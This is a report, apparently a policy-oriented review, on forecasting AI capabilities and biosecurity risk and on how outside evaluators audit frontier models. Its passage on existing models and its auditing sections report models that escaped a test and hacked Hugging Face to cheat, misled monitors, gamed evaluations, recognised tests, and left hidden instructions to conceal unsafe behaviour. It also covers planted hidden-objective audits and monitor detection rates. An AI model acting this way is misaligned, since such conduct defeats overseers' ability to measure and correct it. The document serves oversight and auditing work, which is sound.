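| Quantity at the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research tasks; 1 is a human expert's score) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
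| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competition tasks) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call advancing technology the country's top problem | 2% | 0.6% |

The benchmark forecasts were mostly close, except on Cybench, where the miss was large. Epoch AI suggests that forecasters failed to extend the existing trend, and that many expected companies to avoid publishing high hacking scores. A better understanding of AI would not have corrected the second mistake, which was about how companies behave. Forecasts of developments outside the laboratory were worse. Revenue was nearly double the median forecast, which was low partly because the survey gave an outdated starting figure.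 Public concern was less than a third of its median forecast.

It is hard to know why this group did better than the tournament's participants. They were forecasting one year ahead instead of nearly three, they had seen ChatGPT, and half of them expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030. That expectation may not matter much, because those who held it were no more accurate than those who expected such machines later.

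Several longer-range forecasts already look inaccurate. The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel has regularly questioned more than 300 experts and 60 superforecasters since June 2025. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers a survey that opened on April 20, 2026, and included a question about METR's "time horizon". This is the length of software task that a model can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. The record was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On May 8, before the survey closed, METR estimated the time horizon of a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3.1 hours. More than four fifths of the rise that the experts expected by December had happened in under three weeks.

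Mathematics was a bigger surprise. In 2025 the panel's median expert gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous problems that each carry a $1 million prize. The most optimistic quarter gave at least 81%, and the most pessimistic quarter gave 30% or less. Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge* reports that on November 20, 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of one of these problems, the Riemann hypothesis, which he had developed with Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language for checking mathematics, and two independent groups confirmed it the next day.

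Claude's contribution to the proof of the Riemann hypothesis was clearly substantial. According to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Alpöge has said that Claude often outpaced him and that some of its technical advances were beyond his command of the mathematics. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* mentions that in September OpenAI had already released a solution to another of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, the Navier–Stokes problem about the flow of fluids.

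The event's occurrence is consistent with the 60% forecast, but its early timing is harder to excuse. Spread evenly over 15 years, 60% is 4% a year, and experts who expected AI to keep improving would presumably have given the first year or so less than that. Even someone certain that it would happen by 2040 would have given each year less than 7% if they spread the probability evenly.

The heads of AI companies had predicted much faster progress than the panel had. They had an obvious interest in doing so, but they seem to have been more accurate about mathematics. They have not been right about everything. In December 2024, for example, Elon Musk thought it increasingly likely that AI would surpass any single human by the end of 2025.

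The panel has raised its expectations slightly since 2025. On a ten-point scale of how much a technology changes society, the average expert's expectation for AI in 2040 rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the average superforecaster's from 7.50 to 7.89. In spring 2026, the panel was asked when most of its members would agree that AI matched top professionals at nearly all non-physical work. The median expert gave an 80% chance that this would happen before 2100, and 2050 as the most likely date if it did. Given the panel's record so far, 2050 seems more likely to be too late than too early. But as Understanding AI points out, the ability to prove theorems may not extend far beyond mathematics and programming, in which case the surprises of 2026 are weaker evidence about other work.

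### Estimating harm

Harm from AI depends on what people do with a model as well as what the model can do, so an accurate forecast of capabilities is not enough to predict harm. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* describes a study of both kinds of forecast. In it, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters estimated the chance that humans would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The experts' median estimate was 0.3%. The experts then estimated the risk again, assuming AI had gained various abilities. Their median rose to 1.5% if a model could match the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test.

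In the full study, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median respondent did not expect a model to do this until after 2030. The institute and SecureBio then found that OpenAI's o3 could already do it in April 2025. The median forecast was more than five years too late, even though most of the respondents worked in the field being tested.

Taken literally, the experts' answers implied that the annual risk had just become five times as high, but later forecasters do not seem to have believed this. Before the results of the laboratory trial with novices came out, the Forecasting Research Institute asked another group of 77 people about the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028. Their median estimate was again 0.3%, even though models had passed the threshold by then and the new question was slightly broader, also counting outbreaks that caused $1 trillion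 in damage. The two groups may have had different views. People may also give a striking result more weight when they imagine it than after it has happened, which would be a reason to distrust such estimates.

The first study's estimates for safeguards were more encouraging. The median expert put the risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make an influenza virus. This fell to 0.4% if AI companies also prevented users from bypassing their models' safeguards and the law required companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. The safeguards would therefore remove about 90% of the added risk. If this is right, a review body could greatly reduce the risk by insisting on precautions, even if its members disagree about how dangerous the models are. But the 90% figure relies on the judgement of the same experts whose forecast of the virology test was very inaccurate.

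The 77 later forecasters also predicted the result of the laboratory trial, so their accuracy can be scored on something close to actual harm, which is rarely possible. They included 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. In the trial, 5.2% of the novices with AI and 6.6% of those with only the internet completed all three core tasks.

The median forecasts were 27% with AI and 12% without. Superforecasters were the most accurate, at 16% and 8%. The virologists were the least accurate, at 40% and 30%, and the biosecurity experts were in between. None of the differences between groups was statistically significant, but their ranking stayed the same in more than three quarters of the institute's simulated resamples.

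The virologists' main mistake was to expect 30% of novices to succeed without any AI, perhaps because specialists forget how hard their daily work is for a beginner. They may have been better than the superforecasters at predicting how much difference AI would make, which would reverse the ranking the institute reports. That difference is what matters most to a reviewer deciding whether to release a model. The virologists' median forecasts imply that AI would make success about 1.3 times as likely, while the superforecasters' imply that it would double the chance. Hong and colleagues' pooled estimate for the three core tasks is 1.32, with a 95% range from 0.69 to 2.35. That range is too wide to show that the virologists were right, and a ratio of two medians is a crude measure.

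The novices also found it hard to judge how useful AI was. Over the eight weeks, participants without AI became more convinced it would have helped them, while those who had it came to think it was helping less. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource.

Forecasters therefore underestimated how well models would do on tests, including virology tests, and overestimated what novices could do with the models' help. Superforecasters were less accurate than experts about AI benchmarks but more accurate about how many novices would succeed. A review body that relied on only one of these groups for both questions would have got the less accurate forecast on one of them.

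Seeing the result changed the forecasters' estimates of outbreak risk only a little. Of the 65 who answered again, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The forecasters did regard such trials as relevant, because their median estimate would rise from 0.3% to 0.7% if a later trial found that 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without it.

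The 15 people who had predicted the trial best, ten superforecasters and five biosecurity experts, began with a median estimate of 0.18% for the risk that the trial was meant to inform. The middle half of their estimates ran from 0.01% to 0.725%, so even people who predicted the trial well could disagree about the risk by a factor of more than 70.

The forecasters expected 7% of the AI group to succeed in a repeat of the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. Anthropic found that Fable 5 can give a would-be weapon maker significant uplift, which suggests that these figures may be too low, but only another trial would show whether they are.

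Some forecasts about harm depend on how a company judges its own models. The median forecaster in Epoch AI's review gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk from "medium" to "high" during 2025, and OpenAI did raise it. Epoch AI concludes that forecasters underestimated how much models would help people with only basic training. This may be true of the models that OpenAI released late in the year, but the trial that summer found no significant benefit from the best models available. The forecasters may have judged the models correctly but underestimated how cautious OpenAI would be.

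### Why experts disagree about the largest risks

The widest disagreements are about catastrophes that may be decades away. Williams, who analysed the tournament's biology forecasts with the institute, reports that the median superforecaster gave a 0.012% chance that a disease would drive humanity extinct by 2100. The median biological-risk expert gave 1.01%, more than 80 times as much. Disagreement about AI can be even larger. In a later project with 22 participants, the worried group, all experts, gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, and the sceptics, mainly superforecasters, gave 0.12%.

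The people with the best short-term records do not agree about the long term. Participants' accuracy on the tournament's 38 resolved questions had close to zero correlation with their estimates of each long-term risk, though 38 questions may be too few to reveal a weak relationship. For now, a review body cannot settle the dispute by looking at who has been right so far.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that four months of argument, with incentives to share the best reasons, barely moved either side. They suspect that people look for evidence to confirm their views when there is little risk that events will prove them wrong. In support of this, they note that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years. But one would expect the same pattern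 from someone who sensibly believes that today's systems are fairly safe and that much more capable ones would not be. They also found that these participants overestimated how worried everyone else was, an error that is harder to defend.

Recruitment may explain part of the gap. The institute found many of its experts through organisations that work on existential risk, and Williams warns that the biological-risk experts were not representative of their field. About 42% of all the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Concern about AI is common in that movement. Only seven of the 14 biological-risk experts who took the first survey also completed the last one, so the 1.01% is the median of seven forecasts.

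Those experts and the superforecasters gave fairly similar estimates for particular routes to disaster, such as a laboratory leak or a biological attack, although their overall estimates differed more. The experts may have had some other route in mind, such as an AI that releases a pathogen itself. If not, at least one group's overall estimate was inconsistent with its estimates for the particular routes. A review body could detect this kind of inconsistency by asking for both.

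Forecasters also disagreed about which past events to count. For natural epidemics that kill more than 1% of humanity, most teams started from a historical rate of about 0.3% a year, which would imply a chance of 20% to 24% by 2100. They then argued about how far medicine had reduced that rate. For biological attacks, some forecasters wanted to include failed or suspected attempts, but most counted only successful attacks of the size in question. That gave a rate of zero for terrorists, so these forecasters had to base their whole estimate on judgement.

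Another possible explanation is that many AI experts have never studied the arguments about catastrophic risk. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 people with graduate training or professional experience in machine learning. Their answers formed two clusters. Some saw AI as a tool that people can control and switch off, while others saw it as an agent that may come to resist control. Sixty-three percent of respondents had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only the name. It is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as keeping themselves running. Of the respondents familiar with "scalable oversight" (methods for supervising systems more capable than their supervisors), 15% agreed that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of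 the rest.

Field infers that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with safety research. This is plausible, and it supports the earlier point that a doctorate in machine learning is weak evidence of expertise on risk. But the causation could also run the other way, since people who worry about AI have more reason to learn the vocabulary. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was only −0.23, which explains about 5% of the variation in opinion. Field also gave participants a short passage to read, in most cases a warning about advanced technology, and their views hardly changed. A few minutes' reading is a weak test, but the tournament's participants had months to learn each other's arguments and did not converge either.

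The sample is also small and probably unrepresentative. About 10% of the people Field contacted replied, and most of the safety researchers came from a single fellowship programme. These researchers were somewhat less familiar with the harder machine learning concepts than other respondents, so neither group knew all the relevant material.

Some apparent disagreement among experts comes from the questions they are asked. In Field's survey, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. At least a fifth of respondents must have agreed with both statements, and a newspaper could accurately report either figure alone. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) describes a large survey of AI researchers whose estimates were 2047 for machines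 outperforming humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Some of the 69-year gap could be the time businesses need to adopt the technology, but rewording a question can move the answer by 10 to 15 years even when the definition stays the same.

Small probabilities are even more sensitive to wording. When the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed the public about extinction, people who answered in odds, such as 1 in 10 million, gave estimates roughly a million times lower than people who answered in percentages. The examples of rare events shown with the odds may have caused some of the difference. Experts who already have a number in mind are probably less suggestible, but the tournament did not test this. A review body that sets a limit on acceptable risk should therefore ask for estimates in both forms, and worry if they differ.

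Some disagreement would remain even with better wording. Sarma and colleagues point out that people with similar training, in the same organisation and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions about when advanced AI will arrive and how dangerous it will be. Similarly, the economists, computer scientists, policy specialists and people in the AI industry on the expert panel gave much the same range of forecasts, with about as many differences between the professions as chance would produce. A review body could therefore include one person from each profession and still lack a range of opinion.

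### Opinions about models that already exist

Someone who forecasts benchmarks well may still not know whether a particular model is deceiving its testers. The people with the most exposure to the strongest models work for the companies that built them. On November 24, 2026, Axios reported that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI doubt that their companies' most capable unreleased models can be released safely. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models* summarises the report, which cites more than two dozen sources. The employees are concerned about reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for passing tests and can teach it to game them. They are also concerned that models increasingly conceal their reasoning. Some think that the companies can fix these problems, while others want training to stop.

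The employees' warnings are worth taking seriously because the employees have seen models that no outsider can examine and are speaking against their employers' commercial interests. Some of their claims are also fairly specific. International Business Times' *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models* mentions tests in which models gave misleading explanations to satisfy human monitors, and others in which staff found it difficult or impossible to control the systems. OpenAI had previously acknowledged that two of its models escaped a test environment and hacked the company Hugging Face to cheat on an evaluation.

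But Axios was reporting the opinions of people it did not name. Its two dozen sources are a small part of the staff of two large companies, and worried employees are probably more likely to talk to a journalist. The sources have no published record of predictions, and building a model does not make someone good at estimating the harm it would do.

The companies' replies settle very little. An OpenAI spokesperson told Axios that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company may hold back releases even when doing so hurts its own interests. Neither spokesperson, as reported, disputed that the models are hard to control. Test records could show whether a model misled its monitors and how often, but the companies hold both the records and the models.

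## What outside reviewers can find out about an AI system

An outsider can learn only as much about an unreleased model as its developer allows. In August 2026, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research a lot but had "not yet" doubled the pace. METR got an unusually close look at the company, spending eleven weeks examining how much its research had actually sped up, and published its findings in November.

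The review covered the pace of a company's research rather than the safety of one model, but it followed the usual steps. A reviewer has to settle what the claim is, get access to the evidence, measure something, work out what the measurement implies, and publish. Mistakes can happen at every step, and a non-specialist can catch some of them.

### Settling the claim

METR could read both the public version of Anthropic's risk report and a private one. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how they differed. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate of the speed-up was just below two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97.

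METR suggested that calling a speed-up of 1.97 "roughly two" would have told readers more than calling it less than two. It concluded that the public report understated the acceleration overall, according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. Anyone could have seen the difference by comparing the two versions, even without knowing anything about AI, but outsiders had only the public one.

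Non-specialists can also ask what result would prove a claim false. A reviewer can check the claim "fewer than 1 in 1,000 of these requests get through" by measuring how many do, but "our safeguards are robust" is too vague to disprove.

*Third-Party Assessments* (2025), published by the Frontier Model Forum, an association of frontier AI developers, sorts outside reviewers' work by purpose. "Confirmation" means checking the developer's own work. "Robustness" means testing the same claim by other methods, including attacking the safeguards as a criminal might. "Supplementation" means providing skills the developer lacks, as when a biosecurity specialist helps to design a test. Supplementation may greatly improve the developer's work, but it does not check it.

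Outside reviewers can check a developer's safety assessment in three ways, each with limitations. Reviewers who rerun the developer's tests may find scoring errors or discover that slightly different wording changes the result, but they will repeat any flaw in the tests' design. Reviewers who examine the design may notice that a test of weapon-making ability really measures textbook microbiology, but they cannot see errors that appear only when the test runs. Reviewers who trace the whole argument from results to decision depend on documents, and the Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that these describe the intended safeguards, which may differ from the ones in operation.

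A reviewer provides stronger evidence by using a different method, for the same reason that an independent expert's agreement is stronger evidence than a follower's. METR reviewed Anthropic's report and also made its own estimate, but it used Anthropic's data to do so.

### Getting access

Reviewers can find out very different things depending on what a developer gives them:

| Access | What a reviewer can check | What may stay hidden |
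|---|---|---|
| Public interface | How the released model responds to ordinary and hostile requests | What it could do without its safeguards |
| Version without safeguards | The model's underlying abilities | Whether the safeguards work |
| Raw reasoning | Whether the model considered cheating or noticed a test | Anything the model did not write down |
| Weights and internal activity | Signs of knowledge or goals that do not appear in its answers | How the model came to have them |
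| Training data and intermediate versions | What training rewarded, and when a behaviour first appeared | How staff use the finished model |
| Staff and records | Incidents, internal use and the reasons for decisions | Whatever staff do not know or may not discuss |

Outside reviewers' access has improved a lot. METR grew out of a team at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) that tested GPT-4 before its release in 2023. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* says that ARC needed to experiment on the final version of that model, and be able to train it further, to judge its risks reliably. At the time, METR had only informal arrangements with companies. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot, under way by early 2026, in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning. For a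 review of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, METR also got a version without safeguards and the company's answers to a questionnaire about its key claims. In return, OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the text METR published.

Companies have some good reasons to be careful about what they share with outside reviewers. METR holds the secrets of four developers, which makes it an attractive target. It disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys in March 2026 and spent a substantial amount of its credit on public models. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried and failed to reach internal data. METR believes the attackers got nothing sensitive, but regards both incidents as near misses.

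Some cybersecurity tests deliberately lower a model's safeguards to measure the worst it could do. Models without safeguards are also harder to contain. OpenAI (2026) reported in August that two outside testing partners had found incidents in which its models went beyond the boundaries of a cybersecurity test.

According to the blog Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had Anthropic's internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI, and held about fifteen interviews with staff. The work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people, or about 27 person-weeks. Three researchers investigated OpenAI after its models hacked Hugging Face. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that they spent six days on site, or less than four person-weeks.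 A legislator cannot judge the analysis in either report, but can ask how many people worked on it, for how long, and what they asked for but did not get.

### Measuring something

To measure how fast Anthropic's models were improving, METR used the company's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Bot Mutiny reports that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4. Two possible explanations are that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low and that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies'.

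The choice of method mattered more than the difference between Anthropic's "not yet" and METR's "roughly two". The estimate is still useful, since nearly all the methods indicate that progress has sped up. But a single figure would have hidden most of the uncertainty, and non-specialists can reasonably distrust a review that gives only one figure.

A model can also interfere with its own measurement. METR tried to estimate GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon on software tasks, but the model attempted to cheat more often than any public model METR had tested in the same setup. The result depended heavily on which attempts METR detected and how it counted them. When a model uses a forbidden shortcut, a tester can count the task as a failure, count it as a success, or discard it, and each choice measures something slightly different. Counting it as a failure may understate what the model could do if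 it tried to solve the task honestly, while counting it as a success may overstate this.

Reviewers also increasingly rely on AI to read the evidence. The researchers who investigated the Hugging Face incident had too much material for three people, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. More capable models will probably do this better. Until then, a reviewer should at least have people reread a random sample of what the agents read, and report how often the people and the agents disagreed.

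### From the measurement to the claim

Even if METR could measure perfectly how fast the models improved, it would not know how much of the improvement was due to AI. METR guessed about 80%, but called this substantially uncertain. Suppose progress is 1.9 times as fast as before and AI accounts for 80% of the increase. Without AI, progress would then be about 1.2 times as fast as before, so AI multiplies it by about 1.6. By this rough calculation, Anthropic's statement that AI had not yet doubled its speed could have been true even though its models were improving almost twice as fast as before. METR's estimate also covers only well-specified tasks, so progress on vaguer work may be slower.

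Most safety claims require a longer chain of reasoning, which a developer can set out in a safety case. This is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The developer breaks the main claim into smaller claims that would together establish it, and gives evidence for each. The developer also lists the argument's assumptions and the conditions in which it holds. A reviewer looks for a smaller claim that the evidence does not support, or for a way the main claim could be false even if all the smaller ones were true.

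Suppose a developer claims that a new model cannot meaningfully help a novice make a dangerous virus, citing the laboratory trial in which novices with AI succeeded no more often than novices without it. A reviewer would point out that the trial tested models from mid-2025, and that its results were consistent with AI more than doubling the chance of success at a typical task. The developer has treated a lack of evidence that AI helps as evidence that it does not. The Frontier Model Forum lists this among the common flaws in safety arguments, along with picking favourable data, arguing in a circle and assuming that attackers are incompetent. A non-specialist can learn to spot all four, although it may take a specialist to judge how much they weaken an argument.

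OpenAI has agreed to let Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deception by AI models, assess four claims about subversion, meaning a model's attempts to undermine the controls on itself or its successors. The blogger thezvi quotes the claims in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*: training did not encourage subversion, strong tests do not bring it out, models have not attempted it during internal use, and the reasoning behind it would be detectable.

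A reviewer should probably challenge the claim about detection hardest, because the claim about internal use depends on it. Suppose a model attempted subversion five times. If the monitors catch nine in ten attempts, they almost certainly caught at least one. If they catch one in ten, there is a 59% chance that they missed all five and the company has a clean record anyway. The claim about tests has a similar weakness if testers rely on the model's reasoning to recognise subversion.

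METR has reviewed several written arguments of this kind, including Anthropic's on the risk that its models could cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists what METR had access to beyond the public text: five withheld passages, a draft of the company's own internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR published both its original review and an updated one that accounted for changes Anthropic was expected to make to the report. This is useful because anyone can compare the two and see what changed. If a company corrects its argument before anyone else sees it, the public may get a better argument but never learn what was wrong with the old one.

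### Testing reviewers with planted flaws

Reviewers of real models rarely find out what they missed. Researchers can avoid this problem by planting a flaw in a model and asking people who don't know what the flaw is to find it.

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues describe an experiment at Anthropic in which they gave a language model invented documents about the biases of reward models, the automatic graders that score a model's answers during training. One supposed bias was giving higher scores to recipes that included chocolate. They then trained the model to exploit some of these biases, and it learned to do whatever it believed the graders would reward, including things its training had never rewarded.

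Four teams had three days to investigate a model with a hidden objective. Three teams had the model's weights and training data, and all three found the objective. They questioned the model, searched the training data and looked for telling patterns in the model's internal activity. The fourth team could only send the model messages and read its replies, and it did not find the objective.

This is encouraging about what skilled people can do with good access, and it suggests that access matters a lot. But only one team had limited access, and it may have failed for some other reason. The teams also knew they were in an auditing exercise, so they had good reason to expect a flaw. They did not have to examine a harmless model as well, so the experiment provides little evidence about false alarms, which matter a great deal to a review body that can block a release. Finding a single planted objective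 in three days is also easier than showing that a model has none.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger test, with 56 models that each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, opposing AI regulation or secretly favouring a country. The models do not admit to these behaviours when asked. An AI agent acts as the investigator, so the same audit can be repeated with different tools.

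The agent did best with tools that use another model to send many different prompts to the model under investigation. Tools for looking inside the model sometimes helped, but less. Some tools that worked well on their own did not help the agent, apparently because it could not make good use of their output. The agent's success rate also depended a lot on how the researchers had trained the behaviour into the model.

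These results seem to conflict with the earlier experiment, in which the team that could only talk to the model failed, but the two may be compatible. Human experts may be better than an AI agent at interpreting a model's internals, and an agent can ask far more questions than a human team. *AuditBench* does not establish that reviewers can do without deeper access, since nobody knows whether real flaws resemble planted ones. But a review body could use exercises like these to choose its auditors, just as Cooke used questions with known answers to choose experts, provided it included some models without a planted flaw.

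### When a model recognises a test

A model that behaves well in tests may still behave badly in use, partly because use involves many more tasks. If a model passes 1,000 tests without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3 in 1,000, at 95% confidence. Over a million real tasks, that rate would produce about 3,000 failures.

Tests may also involve different kinds of tasks from those a model performs in actual use. According to OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), testers used to prompt a model the way a user asks a chatbot a question. Models now often work for hours with tools and access to other systems, so question-and-answer tests can miss much of what could go wrong.

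Models increasingly recognise tests, which is a harder problem. In 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote to its testers that it thought it was being tested. The Greek outlet LiFO reports in *«Νομίζω ότι με δοκιμάζετε»* that the model gave signs of noticing something artificial in about 13% of automated scenarios. The true figure may be higher, since a model can notice a test without mentioning it.

Suppose a model breaks the rules in 5% of tempting situations that it believes are real, never does so when it believes it is in a test, and recognises 80% of tests. Testers will see it break the rules in 1% of tests. Running ten times as many tests will make that estimate more precise but no closer to the 5% rate.

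A model's ability to recognise tests has already made one outside review inconclusive. According to the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the report on testing that Anthropic published with the model in February 2026, Apollo Research examined early versions and found no egregious misbehaviour. But the model so often said it was being tested that Apollo did not think it could learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments. Apollo deserves credit for this, because it could easily have reported a clean result. A non-specialist can ask whether a review measured how often the model recognised the tests, and has reason to be suspicious if it did not.

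More realistic tests help, but they may have to keep improving as models do. Reviewers can also look at what models do in training and in ordinary work. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* mentions an OpenAI finding that GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving instructions during training for future versions of itself to hide mistakes and unsafe behaviour from users. An outsider with only the finished model could easily have missed this. Records of training and internal use are therefore some of the most valuable evidence a reviewer can get, but usually only people inside the company can see them.

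### Reviewers inside the companies

Embedded evaluators work inside a company with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that they can observe models during training, follow decisions about those models and talk directly to staff. It also acknowledges that no standards exist yet for what evaluators should see or how they should report it, so each company and evaluator agree on their own terms.

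Anthropic announced in October 2026 that METR staff had begun this kind of work, separately from the review of its research speed. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the architecture of the models. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic is concerned about sharing the architecture because evaluators may also work with its competitors, although the company says it will generally try to share such details when they really matter. METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects cannot see the information available to the six employees.

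OpenAI followed in November with agreements with four organisations. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will study subversion for four months. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project, starting in early December, to check whether OpenAI's own tests would reveal deception and similar behaviour. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that METR will run two assessments, on alignment and monitoring, that focus on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will analyse OpenAI's models during training, mainly to help the company's researchers.

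| Evaluator and company | Access | Freedom to publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Close to that of internal risk staff | No veto by the company; it can require narrow redactions, which METR can criticise publicly |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | The chemical and biological chapter of a risk report | Needs the company's approval |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Selected models, training records and approved staff | Two reports; the company can redact confidential evidence, but not just because it is unfavourable |
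| Transluce at OpenAI | A few models, including at least one internal one, and selected tests and records | Controls its own text, but the company can request redactions, and results on internal-only models stay private |
| METR at OpenAI | Agreed access, narrower than METR had proposed | Publishes independently, subject to redaction |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | "Deep access" to models and systems, not defined further | Will publish what it discovers |

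The protocols in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* also let the company request delays to publication. A short delay is reasonable if a report describes a weakness that somebody could exploit before the company fixes it, but a long delay could hold back a warning until after the release it concerns.

METR has the best terms at Anthropic. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised employee-like access in September, but Transluce says it does not have this. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of OpenAI's assessors seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read staff's internal messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Anthropic's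 other evaluators also have much less freedom than METR, so the contrast with OpenAI is partly due to METR's agreement being more generous than the others.

The rules about staff may matter most. Apollo cannot publish something it learned from a conversation with an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This protects the company from gossip and misunderstandings, but the employees who spoke to Axios about unreleased models had concerns that their companies might not want to confirm. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a statement, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

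Transluce's restriction on internal models has a similar effect. Its complete findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which has authority over the company. But the public report will cover only released models, and the employees' main worry was about unreleased ones.

Redaction makes an evaluator's work hard to check, even when the evaluator is free to publish its conclusions. METR could publish its conclusion about Anthropic's research speed, but the company had redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic quoted by Boston 25 News, accepted that this makes METR's work harder for others to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could show competitors how to go faster. That is a serious reason, since including those details in a safety report could speed up the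 race. But readers then have to trust METR much as they previously had to trust Anthropic. METR has less reason to mislead them, though it may still make mistakes that nobody outside can find.

Reviewers can make this easier to judge by describing what they could not see. After reading the full text of a report, METR assessed Anthropic's redactions against four criteria, including their scope. In 2025, METR found the redactions to an earlier report justified on balance. Transluce plans to list what it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected its conclusions. A legislator who cannot follow the tests can still use such a list to ask the company why it refused a request.

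## How reviewers are chosen, paid and held to account: evidence from other fields

A reviewer with good access and the right skills may still write a softer report than the evidence supports. Suppose a company hires an auditor, who finds a serious fault. If the auditor reports it, there is some chance q that the company will hire somebody else next year, which would cost the auditor an amount V. If the auditor hides it, there is some chance p that someone will find out, which would cost the auditor an amount L in fines, lost licences or lost reputation. An auditor who cares only about money will hide the fault if

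qV > pL.

In an invented example, an auditor's contract is worth $100,000, honestly reporting a fault carries a 50% risk of losing it, and being caught hiding the fault would cost the auditor $1 million. If the chance of being caught is 2%, hiding the fault saves the auditor $50,000 on average and costs $20,000 on average, so the auditor gains by hiding it. If the chance is 20%, the average cost rises to $200,000, and the auditor does better to report the fault. The auditor would also do better to report it if the company could not choose its auditor, because an honest report would then carry no risk of losing the contract.

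Most auditors care about more than money, and probably few set out to lie. But a report involves many small judgements, such as whether to repeat an odd reading, and auditors who depend on a client may make these in the client's favour without noticing. A reviewer may also go easy on a company for reasons unrelated to the fee.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

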